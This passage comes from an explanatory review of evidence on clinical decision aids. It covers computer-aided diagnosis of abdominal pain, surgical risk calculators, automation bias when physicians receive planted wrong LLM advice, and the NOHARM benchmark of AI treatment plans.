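The first doctor's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone, and to 64.8% with the form and the computer. With all three, every hospital averaged at least 68%. In a statistical analysis, the form and the computer accounted for gains of about equal size.

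Part of the form's benefit may have come from making doctors commit to a diagnosis. Before the program arrived, some wrote down none, which counted as an error. But firm, wrong diagnoses also fell from 44.0% to 31.3%, so the improvement did not come only from doctors recording a diagnosis where they would once have left a blank.

The computer's contribution is more surprising, because the program was much less accurate than in the first trial. It was right in only 68.2% of the 5,739 cases in which a doctor or research assistant ran it and the researchers knew the final diagnosis. Adams and colleagues point out that their study relied on more junior doctors than the original, which had relied on registrars. The program depended on the doctor's examination, so if a junior doctor missed a tender spot, that finding would be missing from the program's data too.

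Even so, the program's 68.2% accuracy was better than the 56.7% that junior doctors managed with the form alone, though worse than the 74.2% that surgical teams achieved after tests and consultation. The program could therefore have corrected some of the junior doctors' mistakes. These figures come from somewhat different sets of patients, and the computer's cases were harder because doctors often skipped it when they thought the diagnosis was obvious. Still, the figures suggest that a rule requiring doctors to follow the program might have helped at the first examination but done harm a few hours later.

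Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter (1992), in *How does computer-aided diagnosis improve the management of acute abdominal pain?*, studied 5,193 patients from one hospital and found that the main benefit was the accurate early diagnosis of non-specific abdominal pain. This matters when half the patients have nothing that needs an operation, because a doctor who recognises that early can send them home. In the first trial, the program had put 137 patients in this category, and 136 of them belonged there.

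Their analysis is probably not independent of the 1986 study, because Wellwood was a surgeon at Whipps Cross Hospital in London, which had contributed 5,194 patients to that study. But the 1986 figures for Whipps Cross fit the explanation well. The hospital admitted 28.8% of its patients with non-specific pain before the program arrived and 18.9% afterwards.

Graham Sutton was much more critical of this research. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), a review in the *British Journal of Surgery*, he accepted that patients had done better after the program was introduced, but credited structured forms and, to a lesser degree, feedback. He thought the studies were poorly designed, biased and selectively reported. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), he then tested the program on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48% to 59% of cases, depending on the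 hospital, and an amended version was right in 56% to 62%. The doctors were right in 65%. Sutton concluded that computer systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

The Scottish figures are a good reason not to let such a program overrule a doctor, but they don't prove that it was useless. A program that is right 55% of the time can still catch some of the mistakes of a doctor who is right 65% of the time, if the two make different mistakes. The doctor would then need to know when to follow its advice. None of these papers reports how often doctors accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice, so they can't show whether doctors could tell the difference.

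Forms do not always help either. Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson (2015), in *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance*, followed 3,073 patients with acute abdominal pain at a Swedish hospital whose doctors used a structured schedule. The preliminary diagnosis was correct in 54%, compared with 58% of 790 patients the year before. The difference is small, and the researchers confirmed the final diagnosis only after at least a year, but the results show no sign of the 11-point gain that British doctors made with their form. Perhaps the British doctors gained partly because they knew they were in a trial with an enthusiastic project leader. Adams and colleagues themselves thought the package had created a climate that motivated inexperienced doctors to do the work properly.

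The Leeds studies are stronger evidence for the value of careful examination and prompt feedback than for the value of the computer's diagnosis. The diagnosis probably helped the junior doctors in 1986, but the surgeons in 1971 improved without seeing it in time to use it.

Clyma and Lancaster (1993) report in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* that seven health districts in north-west England tried the system in 1987, but only two still used it routinely twelve months later. The time it took was probably one obstacle. Adams and colleagues surveyed users after their own trial, and 76 replied. Almost all said the system had affected their practice, but 30% said it took too long when they were busy.

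### Risk calculators changed surgeons' estimates but not their decisions

The Leeds program gave surgeons a probable diagnosis. A risk calculator usually takes the diagnosis as given and estimates what will happen if the surgeon operates. One might expect surgeons to operate more often when the calculator shows less risk than they had feared.

In the largest trial of this, *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making*, Sacks and colleagues sent 779 US surgeons four vignettes in which the best treatment was uncertain. The vignettes described one patient each with mesenteric ischaemia (a loss of blood supply to the bowel), gastrointestinal bleeding, a blocked small bowel and appendicitis. The researchers randomly chose 395 of the surgeons to see a risk calculator's figures as well. Each surgeon estimated the chance of serious complications or death, then rated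 on a five-point scale how likely they were to recommend an operation.

| Vignette | Calculator's figure | Surgeons' average estimate without it | Surgeons' average estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesenteric ischaemia | 25% | 64.6% | 43.7% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 38% | 53.4% | 47.7% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 14% | 17.5% | 13.6% |
| Appendicitis | 5% | 24.4% | 13.4% |

Surgeons who saw the calculator's figures gave estimates that were closer to those figures and varied less between surgeons. The average estimate moved a little more than halfway towards the calculator's figure for mesenteric ischaemia and appendicitis, but only about a third of the way for bleeding. Some surgeons who held back may have had a reason, such as a detail in the vignette that the calculator did not use. The paper calls the new estimates more accurate, which is true only if the calculator's figures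 were right.

All four averages fell, so the operations looked safer to the surgeons who had seen the calculator. Yet their average willingness to operate was 3.7 out of 5, the same as in the other group. Because that figure is an average across the four vignettes, opposite changes in two of them could have cancelled out, but there was no general shift towards surgery.

A similar experiment with 333 urologists found the same thing. The researchers wrote six vignettes about prostate, kidney and bladder cancer and randomly assigned the urologists to see a visual display of the risks, the same kind of information as numbers, or neither. *Visual and numeric risk information reduces variation in surgeon risk perception* (2023) reports that both formats made the urologists' estimates less varied, particularly for the patient's chance of dying from something other than the cancer. A second report,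 *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior*, found that the share recommending surgery ranged from 19.2% to 68.8% depending on the patient, but did not differ significantly between the three groups for any patient.

The risk information did affect how the urologists prepared for surgery. In some cases the groups differed in whether they asked for preoperative care or for a check of the patient's heart or lungs. This is a sensible use of a risk estimate, since a surgeon who learns that a patient has a high chance of heart trouble may still think the operation is right but send the patient to a cardiologist first. A study that recorded only whether surgeons chose to operate would have missed this change in preparation.

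In a smaller trial, seeing a calculator's output did not significantly change even clinicians' risk estimates. *Evaluating the Influence of a Risk Calculator on Physician Risk Perception* (2026) concerned IPMNs, growths in the ducts of the pancreas that sometimes turn into cancer. Patients often have scans for years to check for this, and a calculator could identify those who can safely stop. The researchers gave 72 clinicians three vignettes of low-risk patients and showed 37 of them the calculator's output as well. In the first vignette, the two groups put the chance of progression at about 8.4% and 8.5%. Neither their estimates nor their recommendations about further scans differed significantly in any vignette. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

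### Better predictions about liver metastases

A 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* had a more encouraging result, but it tested predictions rather than decisions. Chen, Tong and Deng report that 12 surgical oncologists assessed the records of 166 patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. Each surgeon assessed every patient twice, once with a prediction tool and once without, at least five weeks apart to make them less likely to remember their first answer. According to the study's protocol, *A Multi-Reader Multi-Case Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate the Performance Improvement* (2025), the tool was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

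The main measure was how well the surgeons predicted death within three years, expressed as the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a surgeon gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died in that period than to one who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For example, suppose a surgeon gives risks of 70% and 40% to two patients who died, and 50%, 30% and 20% to three who survived. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The surgeon gave the higher risk to the patient who died in every pair except the one with risks of 40% and 50%, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

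With the tool, the surgeons' AUC rose by 0.091 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.181), so they would rank about nine more pairs of patients correctly out of every hundred. The true gain could be as large as 18 pairs in a hundred or as small as one in a thousand, which would be too small for patients to notice. The tool also improved accuracy on the study's other measures of prognosis, which makes a real benefit more likely. Junior and mid-level surgeons gained most.

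A higher AUC does not guarantee that the percentages are right. If the surgeon in the example halved all five of her estimates, her AUC would still be 0.83, but she would tell a patient deciding whether to have major surgery that his risk of dying was 35% instead of her original 70%.

Chen and colleagues also found that surgeons using the tool were more confident and took about two and a half minutes per case instead of three. Speed and confidence are welcome if the tool is right about the patient, but they make a surgeon less likely to notice if it is wrong.

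### Why a better estimate may not change the decision

Surgeons who stick to their plan after seeing a more accurate estimate may be ignoring the evidence, or they may be reasoning correctly. The estimate should change their decision only if it makes a different option look best.

A surgeon might think that the patient with mesenteric ischaemia has a 90% chance of dying or being seriously harmed without an operation. She should then operate whether she puts the risk of the operation at 65% or lowers it to 44% after using the calculator. Her estimate would have improved by 21 percentage points, but her decision would have been right with either figure.

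The same can happen in the other direction. If another surgeon believes antibiotics will cure a patient's appendicitis with a 10% risk of serious trouble, antibiotics still look safer after the estimated risk of surgery drops from 24% to 13%.

In both examples, the surgeon needs to know what will happen if she does not operate, and most surgical risk calculators don't estimate this. Calculators built from records of operations, such as the American College of Surgeons' calculator, have no data on patients who went without surgery. The American College of Surgeons' calculator also covers only the first 30 days, so it leaves out any later benefit.

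*Surgeon Perception of Risk and Benefit in the Decision to Operate* (2016), a survey by the same researchers, supports this explanation. The researchers asked 767 surgeons about the same four conditions, including the risks and benefits of not operating. The surgeons were almost evenly divided on whether to operate in three of the four cases, according to HealthExec's *Surgeons' perceptions of risk of operations vary widely*. They were more likely to operate if they expected more benefit from the operation or more danger without it. The calculator in the trial didn't estimate either of these. The survey can't prove that these beliefs caused the decision, because a surgeon who has already decided to operate may then describe not operating as dangerous.

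The missing alternative explains the urologists' decisions less well, because their questionnaire asked about the chance of dying from the cancer both with and without surgery, so they had considered both. The researchers suspected that intuition influenced the urologists more than the numbers did. *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, a follow-up presented to the American Urological Association, looked at the "gist" of a risk, meaning a person's rough sense of what it amounts to. One surgeon may hear "a 12% chance of a serious complication" and think "fairly safe", while another thinks "dangerous". They would write down the same estimate but recommend different treatments. As the title indicates, the researchers concluded that gist affects surgeons' decisions more than the numeric estimate does.

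Intuition of this kind can be reasonable, because a 12% risk is acceptable for some patients and too high for others, depending on what they stand to gain and what they fear most. It becomes a problem if the surgeon's sense of "fairly safe" is based more on how her last few operations went than on the patient.

Researchers in the pancreatic trial asked clinicians what level of cancer risk would make them change their recommendation. The median was 8% or 9% in each vignette, but the middle half of the answers in the first vignette ranged from 2% to 13%. If a calculator gave that patient a 5% risk and everyone believed it, some clinicians would stop the scans and others would continue. A more accurate calculator would not resolve this disagreement. The clinicians would have to agree on how much risk justifies years of scans, or ask the patient.

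Treating the unchanged decisions in these experiments as errors would also be unfair. Sacks and colleagues chose cases in which the best treatment was uncertain, and the urology researchers chose cases in which surgery and its alternatives were both reasonable. Choosing such cases was a good way to give the risk figures a chance to change decisions. But these cases had no correct decision, so neither experiment can show that surgeons reject good advice.

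Some calculators do show the alternatives. Fred Hutch's *A risk calculator for a patient with clinical T1 renal cortical mass* is for people with a kidney tumour of up to 7 cm. It shows the risk of dying from the cancer after removing the whole kidney, removing part of it, destroying the tumour with heat or cold, or monitoring the tumour, alongside the risk of dying from something else.

The study behind it, *A clinical decision aid to support personalized treatment selection*, gives the example of a frail patient with several other illnesses. The predicted chance of dying from the kidney cancer within five years is between 2.9% and 5.6%, depending on the treatment. The chance of dying from something else is 29%. The risk of a severe complication within 90 days is 1.9% if surgeons remove the whole kidney and 5.8% if they remove part of it. A surgeon who saw all these figures, rather than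 only the complication rates, might ask whether to operate at all before choosing between the two operations.

Estimates for the alternatives are harder to trust than estimates for surgery. Doctors tend to monitor patients they consider too frail for an operation, or whose tumours look harmless, so these patients differ from those who have surgery. The researchers list this selection bias among their study's limitations. If the monitored patients had slower-growing tumours than the statistics could account for, the calculator would overstate the safety of monitoring for a patient who would normally have surgery.

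## How often do physicians follow advice that is wrong?

The risk-calculator experiments used cases with no single right decision, so they couldn't show how surgeons respond to wrong advice. Other studies gave clinicians cases with known answers and advice that was sometimes wrong. Their estimates of how often clinicians follow wrong advice range from about 7% to well over half, largely because the studies counted different things.

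### Errors planted in an LLM's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional references, or both.

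Half the physicians received ChatGPT's original recommendations, which had no errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians then scored each answer without knowing which group it came from. They scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

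These averages cover all six vignettes, although the two groups received different advice in only three:

$$\text{difference over six} = \frac{3 \times \text{difference in faulty three} + 3 \times \text{difference in clean three}}{6}$$

If the groups did equally well on the clean vignettes, the overall difference of 14 points means a difference of 28 points on the faulty ones. For the top diagnosis, the difference on the faulty vignettes was about 37 points. The true figures could be lower, because a physician who catches one error may start to distrust good advice too, and some of the overall difference would then come from the clean vignettes.

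Even the 28 points would not be the harm done by consulting ChatGPT, because the comparison group had correct advice. No group worked without AI. The gap therefore combines two quantities:

$$\underbrace{(\text{right advice} - \text{no advice})}_{\text{help missed}} + \underbrace{(\text{no advice} - \text{wrong advice})}_{\text{harm done}}$$

Suppose physicians score 85% on the three faulty vignettes with correct advice and 57% with wrong advice. If they would have scored 80% alone, the wrong advice lowered their score by 23 points. If they would have scored 60% alone, it lowered their score by only 3 points, and the other 25 points of the gap are the improvement that correct advice would have produced. The trial's results are consistent with both possibilities, and a hospital deciding whether to introduce the tool would want to know which is true.

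The trial also compared two groups of physicians, rather than each physician's answers before and after advice, so it doesn't measure how often physicians resisted wrong advice. It does show that physicians with 20 hours of training could still be misled by errors in an LLM's advice, even when they were free to ignore it.

### Would a colleague's mistake have had the same effect?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who have also proposed a scheme for when doctors should defer to AI, argue that the trial should not be read as evidence of automation bias, because misinformation from a colleague has the same effect. If so, the physicians may have been willing to take advice whether it came from a person or a machine.

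A study would need three groups of physicians to separate the two explanations. One would receive wrong advice labelled as an AI's, another the same advice labelled as a colleague's, and the third no advice. A difference between the first two groups would show an effect specific to automation. Comparing each of them with the third would show how much harm the wrong advice did.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays, each with advice, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received wrong advice on two of the X-rays.

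Both groups were much less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it about as often. A survey of surgeons' trust in AI could therefore be misleading about how often they follow its advice.

The result supports the objection, with some limits. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment with the same materials but only correct advice, physicians were more accurate when the advice was labeled as AI, so the label can matter in some conditions. Neither experiment tested whether an LLM's own writing is more persuasive than a colleague's. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls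 it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

Whether a physician followed wrong advice because it came from a machine or would have followed it from anyone makes little difference to the patient, but it matters more for deciding what to fix. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can show them its answer before they have formed a view. A program can also give the same wrong answer about every similar patient in a hospital.

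### Mistakes that would have happened anyway

An older study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), includes a comparison without AI. It surveyed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, mostly before ChatGPT's release. Participants read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

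Participants judged two vignettes without AI predictions and then six with them. A standard model made three of the six predictions, and a model that the researchers had made systematically biased made the other three. About half also saw an image that explained the prediction by showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

| Advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
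|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | n/a |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, while the standard model raised it by 2.9. If those figures held elsewhere, clinicians would be more accurate without the tool once it was biased in more than about 20% of cases (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)).

The explanations showed that the biased model relied on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected clinicians to notice this and discount the prediction. With the biased model, the explanations improved accuracy by only 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the harm came from diagnosing diseases the patients didn't have.

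Clinicians always saw the two vignettes without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison a little. But the standard and biased predictions both came afterwards, and clinicians did better than their starting point with the standard predictions and much worse with the biased ones.

A tool often makes mistakes on the same cases that physicians do, so comparing similar cases with and without advice matters. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), physicians were less accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong even when they saw no AI prediction. A researcher who counted only the wrong answers given after wrong advice would blame the advice for some errors that physicians would have made without it.

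In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all chosen to be hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only 140 consultations.

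When the doctors could see the suggestions, the AI was wrong in 51 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 29 (57%). When the suggestions were hidden, the AI was wrong in 47, and the doctor's first diagnosis still matched its mistake in 19 (40%). Doctors would therefore have made most of the matching mistakes without seeing the suggestions. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37), so seeing the wrong suggestions may have had no effect.

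Part of this overlap may be specific to the study's design. The AI had access only to the conversation, so if the doctor forgot to ask about a symptom, neither had that information. After adjustment, doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. In the easiest quarter of cases, however, they did about 8 points worse with it, according to an exploratory analysis. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the tool.

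### Pathologists who changed their answers

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They judged the images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. These estimates matter because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

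Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test, as the true value. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, or about 7%, an expert whose first estimate was correct followed the AI to the wrong side of 25%. They note that a 2012 review of other medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11%.

The experts made only 29 switches in the other direction, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. By this measure the AI introduced more mistakes than it corrected, yet the experts' estimates came closer to the truth on average. This is possible because an estimate can improve without crossing the 25% line, as when an expert moves from 60% to 45% and the true figure is 40%. The choice of genetic test, however, depends on which side of that line the estimate falls.

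The AI may not have caused all 38 switches. Pathologists' answers vary a good deal on this task, and one who answers 23% today might answer 27% in two weeks without any advice. A control group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

Time pressure is common in clinical work, and an editorial published with Jabbour and colleagues' study warned that it would probably compound errors from automation bias, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by giving the experts a ten-second countdown for half the images. The experts switched from right to wrong equally often with and without the countdown, 19 out of 280 each time. In those cases, their average error was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points against 19.4, but this could be chance because there were only 19 cases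 on each side and the errors varied widely.

There is better evidence that the countdown made experts rely more on the AI. The researchers measured how far each expert moved from the first estimate towards the AI's. An expert who first said 20%, saw the AI's 40% and settled on 30% scored 0.5 for moving halfway. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). More experienced experts moved less. A countdown on each image is rather artificial pressure, though, since a busy pathologist can spend longer on a hard slide and less on the next.

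A trial in lung pathology had a much more favourable result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists judged 658 cases with and without the researchers' own AI system, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without it and 91.7% with it, and the median time per diagnosis fell by 18.3%. One task was to tell benign from malignant tissue in frozen sections, which pathologists examine during an operation so that the surgeon can decide how to proceed.

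The gain of 8.5 points equals the mistakes corrected minus the mistakes introduced. With AI, the pathologists were wrong in 8.3% of cases. Without it, they may have been right about none, some or all of those, so they switched from right to wrong in between 0% and 8.3% of all cases. The rate that Rosbach and colleagues found, about 7%, lies within that range. One AI system could therefore raise accuracy a great deal while misleading pathologists as often as another that helped them little.

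### Why the rates differ

Much of the variation in reported rates comes from researchers using different denominators. Suppose a physician judges 100 cases and initially gets 70 right. The tool is wrong in 30 cases, including 20 that she initially got right. She gives up her right answer in 7 of those 20. In 8 of the other 10, she had already made the same mistake as the tool and keeps her answer.

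| What the researcher counts | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given up for the tool's wrong one | All 100 judgements | 7% |
| Right answers given up for the tool's wrong one | The 70 cases she first had right | 10% |
| Right answers given up for the tool's wrong one | The 20 cases she first had right and the tool had wrong | 35% |
| Final answers that match the tool's wrong one | The 30 cases the tool had wrong | 50% |

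All four percentages describe the same physician. Rosbach and colleagues' 7% is the first kind of figure, and Cusacovich and colleagues' 57% is the last kind. The third row gives a resistance rate of 65%. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians, found a nearly identical rate of 64.6%. Physicians in that study gave up about a third of their right answers when the LLM contradicted them. That result is not necessarily worse than Rosbach and colleagues' 7%, because the two are different kinds of percentage.

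A figure like the one in the first row also depends on how often the tool errs. If the tool in the example were wrong in only 3 cases out of 100, and the physician had been right in 2 of those, the same 35% tendency to give way would change 0.7% of her judgements from right to wrong. Most experiments have a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half the vignettes of one group, and Gaube and colleagues put them in a quarter of the cases. Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system, but it made substantial errors on about half the images, partly because the images came from collections it had not been trained on.

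A more accurate tool gives wrong advice less often, but it may also make physicians less watchful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Like the Qazi trial, this experiment compares wrong advice with right advice, so the differences overstate how much wrong advice harms accuracy compared with working alone.

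Expertise helped in most of these studies, but by varying amounts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each experience level had only three readers, so one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's advice could have made a large difference.

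Gaube and colleagues found that 27.5% of radiologists and 41.7% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. They describe these physicians as susceptible, but if every radiologist had an even chance of catching each error, about a quarter would miss both by luck. The figures show that radiologists did better as a group, but they are a poor guide to which individual radiologists need watching.

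Committing to an answer before seeing the advice probably also affects how often clinicians follow wrong advice. Someone who has written down "appendicitis" has a reason to compare the tool's answer with her own, while someone who sees the tool's answer first may look mainly for signs that it is right. The physicians in Gaube and colleagues' experiment saw the advice along with the X-ray. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, so they had probably forgotten many of them. These studies differ in too many other ways to show how much the order contributed.

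A clinician can reject a tool's wrong diagnosis and still follow its advice when deciding what to do for the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents read breast images alongside risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where they classified the image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed their plan for the patient to match the estimate. A study that recorded only the classification would have counted these cases as successes.

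### How much of this applies to surgeons?

Most of these experiments tested radiologists, pathologists, family doctors or hospital physicians. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one that tested surgeons. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs, and their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Like the lung trial's result, this is a net figure. The neurosurgeons were also reading scans, not deciding whether to operate.

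How often a surgeon resists wrong advice probably depends on the question. When she judges a tender abdomen, her rate may be closer to that of the very experienced radiologists. But surgeons usually used OpenEvidence to look up things outside surgery, and for those questions their rate may be closer to that of the physicians who read X-rays outside their specialty.

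## How often do physicians reject advice that is right?

Rejection of correct advice is harder to study than acceptance of wrong advice, because a physician who leaves a good suggestion out of the plan may have rejected it, overlooked it or thought it too obvious to write down. The most detailed evidence comes from a study that counted all omissions, whatever the reason.

### How NOHARM scores a treatment plan

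*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford. The cases cover ten specialties, including cardiology, neurology and infectious diseases, but none is surgical. The figures below come from the 2026 revision and differ from those in the first version.

The researchers asked eight LLMs for both good and bad suggestions of what a physician might do in each case, then merged the duplicates. That left 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up visit. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings.

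| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 | The plan should include it | Leaving it out (mild, moderate or severe harm) |
| 4, 5 or 6 | Uncertain | Nothing |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The plan should not include it | Recommending it (mild, moderate or severe harm) |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so.

The researchers tested 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. They used another LLM to match each answer to the list of actions. A physician who did exactly what a system advised and nothing else would have risked severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the safest system and 24.6% with the least safe. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

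More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard for a physician to catch. She can object to a dangerous drug when she sees it in an AI's plan, but a plan that omits an urgent referral may still look sensible.

Errors of the more visible kind did occur. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction five days after receiving an immunotherapy drug. She turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next dose slowly, after other drugs to prevent a reaction. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergist.

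The omission rate probably overstates the danger. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and the grading LLM often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Wu and colleagues warn that their percentages describe performance on this set of cases, not rates of harm to real patients. The clinical tools did better than the general LLMs, whereas the *Nature Medicine* comparison found the opposite.

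### Good advice that physicians left out

The researchers then used the same 100 cases to test 101 US physicians, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six cases. They could use only conventional resources for two cases, could chat with GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use anything they liked for the last two. The researchers varied the order of these conditions so that practice or tiredness would not favour one of them.

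Physicians scored modestly higher when they had access to AI, but still below many AI systems working alone. Some made little use of the AI, and those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case. Physicians who used AI did considerably better than those who didn't, though they may also have been more skilled or had easier cases.

The chat transcripts covered 222 cases in which a physician sent at least one message. GPT-5.4 often recommended something appropriate that the physician left out. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice.

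An invented case shows how this can happen. The benchmark gives mild, moderate and severe items 1, 8 and 24 points. Suppose a good plan would contain one action whose omission risks severe harm, two whose omission risks moderate harm, and four minor ones, for a total of 44 points. Recall is the share of those points that a plan earns. Precision is the share of points in the plan that belong to good actions. The score combines them:

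$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The physician includes the most important action and two minor ones. The AI includes the most important action, one of the moderate ones and the other two minor ones, but also recommends something moderately harmful.

| Plan | Points for good actions | Points for bad actions | Recall | Precision | Score |
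|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's | 26 | 0 | 59% | 100% | 74% |
| AI's | 34 | 8 | 77% | 81% | 79% |
| Both combined | 36 | 8 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Combined, without the bad action | 36 | 0 | 82% | 100% | 90% |

The combined plan beats the AI's because the physician thought of two things the AI missed. It also contains the AI's harmful suggestion, so its higher score doesn't mean physicians should copy all of the AI's advice. They would do best by adding only the good advice, but Wu and colleagues' calculation did not test whether they could tell it from the bad.

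The study also can't show how often physicians adopted correct advice, because they did not write a plan before consulting the AI. A physician who left out a correct recommendation may have considered and rejected it, or may have stopped reading halfway through a long answer. A hospital would need to know which, because a shorter answer could fix only the second problem.

### When does a physician's review improve the answer?

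If physicians using AI score below AI alone, their review may be making its advice worse. Whether it does depends on how many of the tool's mistakes the physician catches and how many of its right answers she spoils. Where each case has one right answer, review raises accuracy above the tool's own if

$$\text{resistance rate} \times R > (1 - \text{adoption rate}) \times T$$

Here $R$ is the number of cases in which only the physician was right at first, and $T$ is the number in which only the tool was right.

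Suppose the physician resists wrong advice 65% of the time, about the rate in the study of 46 physicians described earlier. If she and the tool are equally accurate, and each is right in 10 cases where the other is wrong, she catches 6.5 of the tool's mistakes on average. Her review improves on the tool alone as long as she accepts more than 35% of its correct advice in the cases she would have gotten wrong. Now suppose the tool is right in 90 of 100 cases and she is right in 75, with 5 cases that only she gets right and 20 that only the tool gets right. She catches 3.25 mistakes on average, so she must accept at least 84% of the tool's correct advice in those 20 cases to avoid doing worse than the tool alone.

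This treats all mistakes as equally bad. A physician who wrongly overrode four low-stakes recommendations but stopped one fatal dose would have lowered the tool's accuracy and still done more good than harm.

Experiments in many fields are consistent with the arithmetic. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary.

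People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than the people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

One set of experiments shows both patterns. The AI was right 73% of the time on each task.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
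|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

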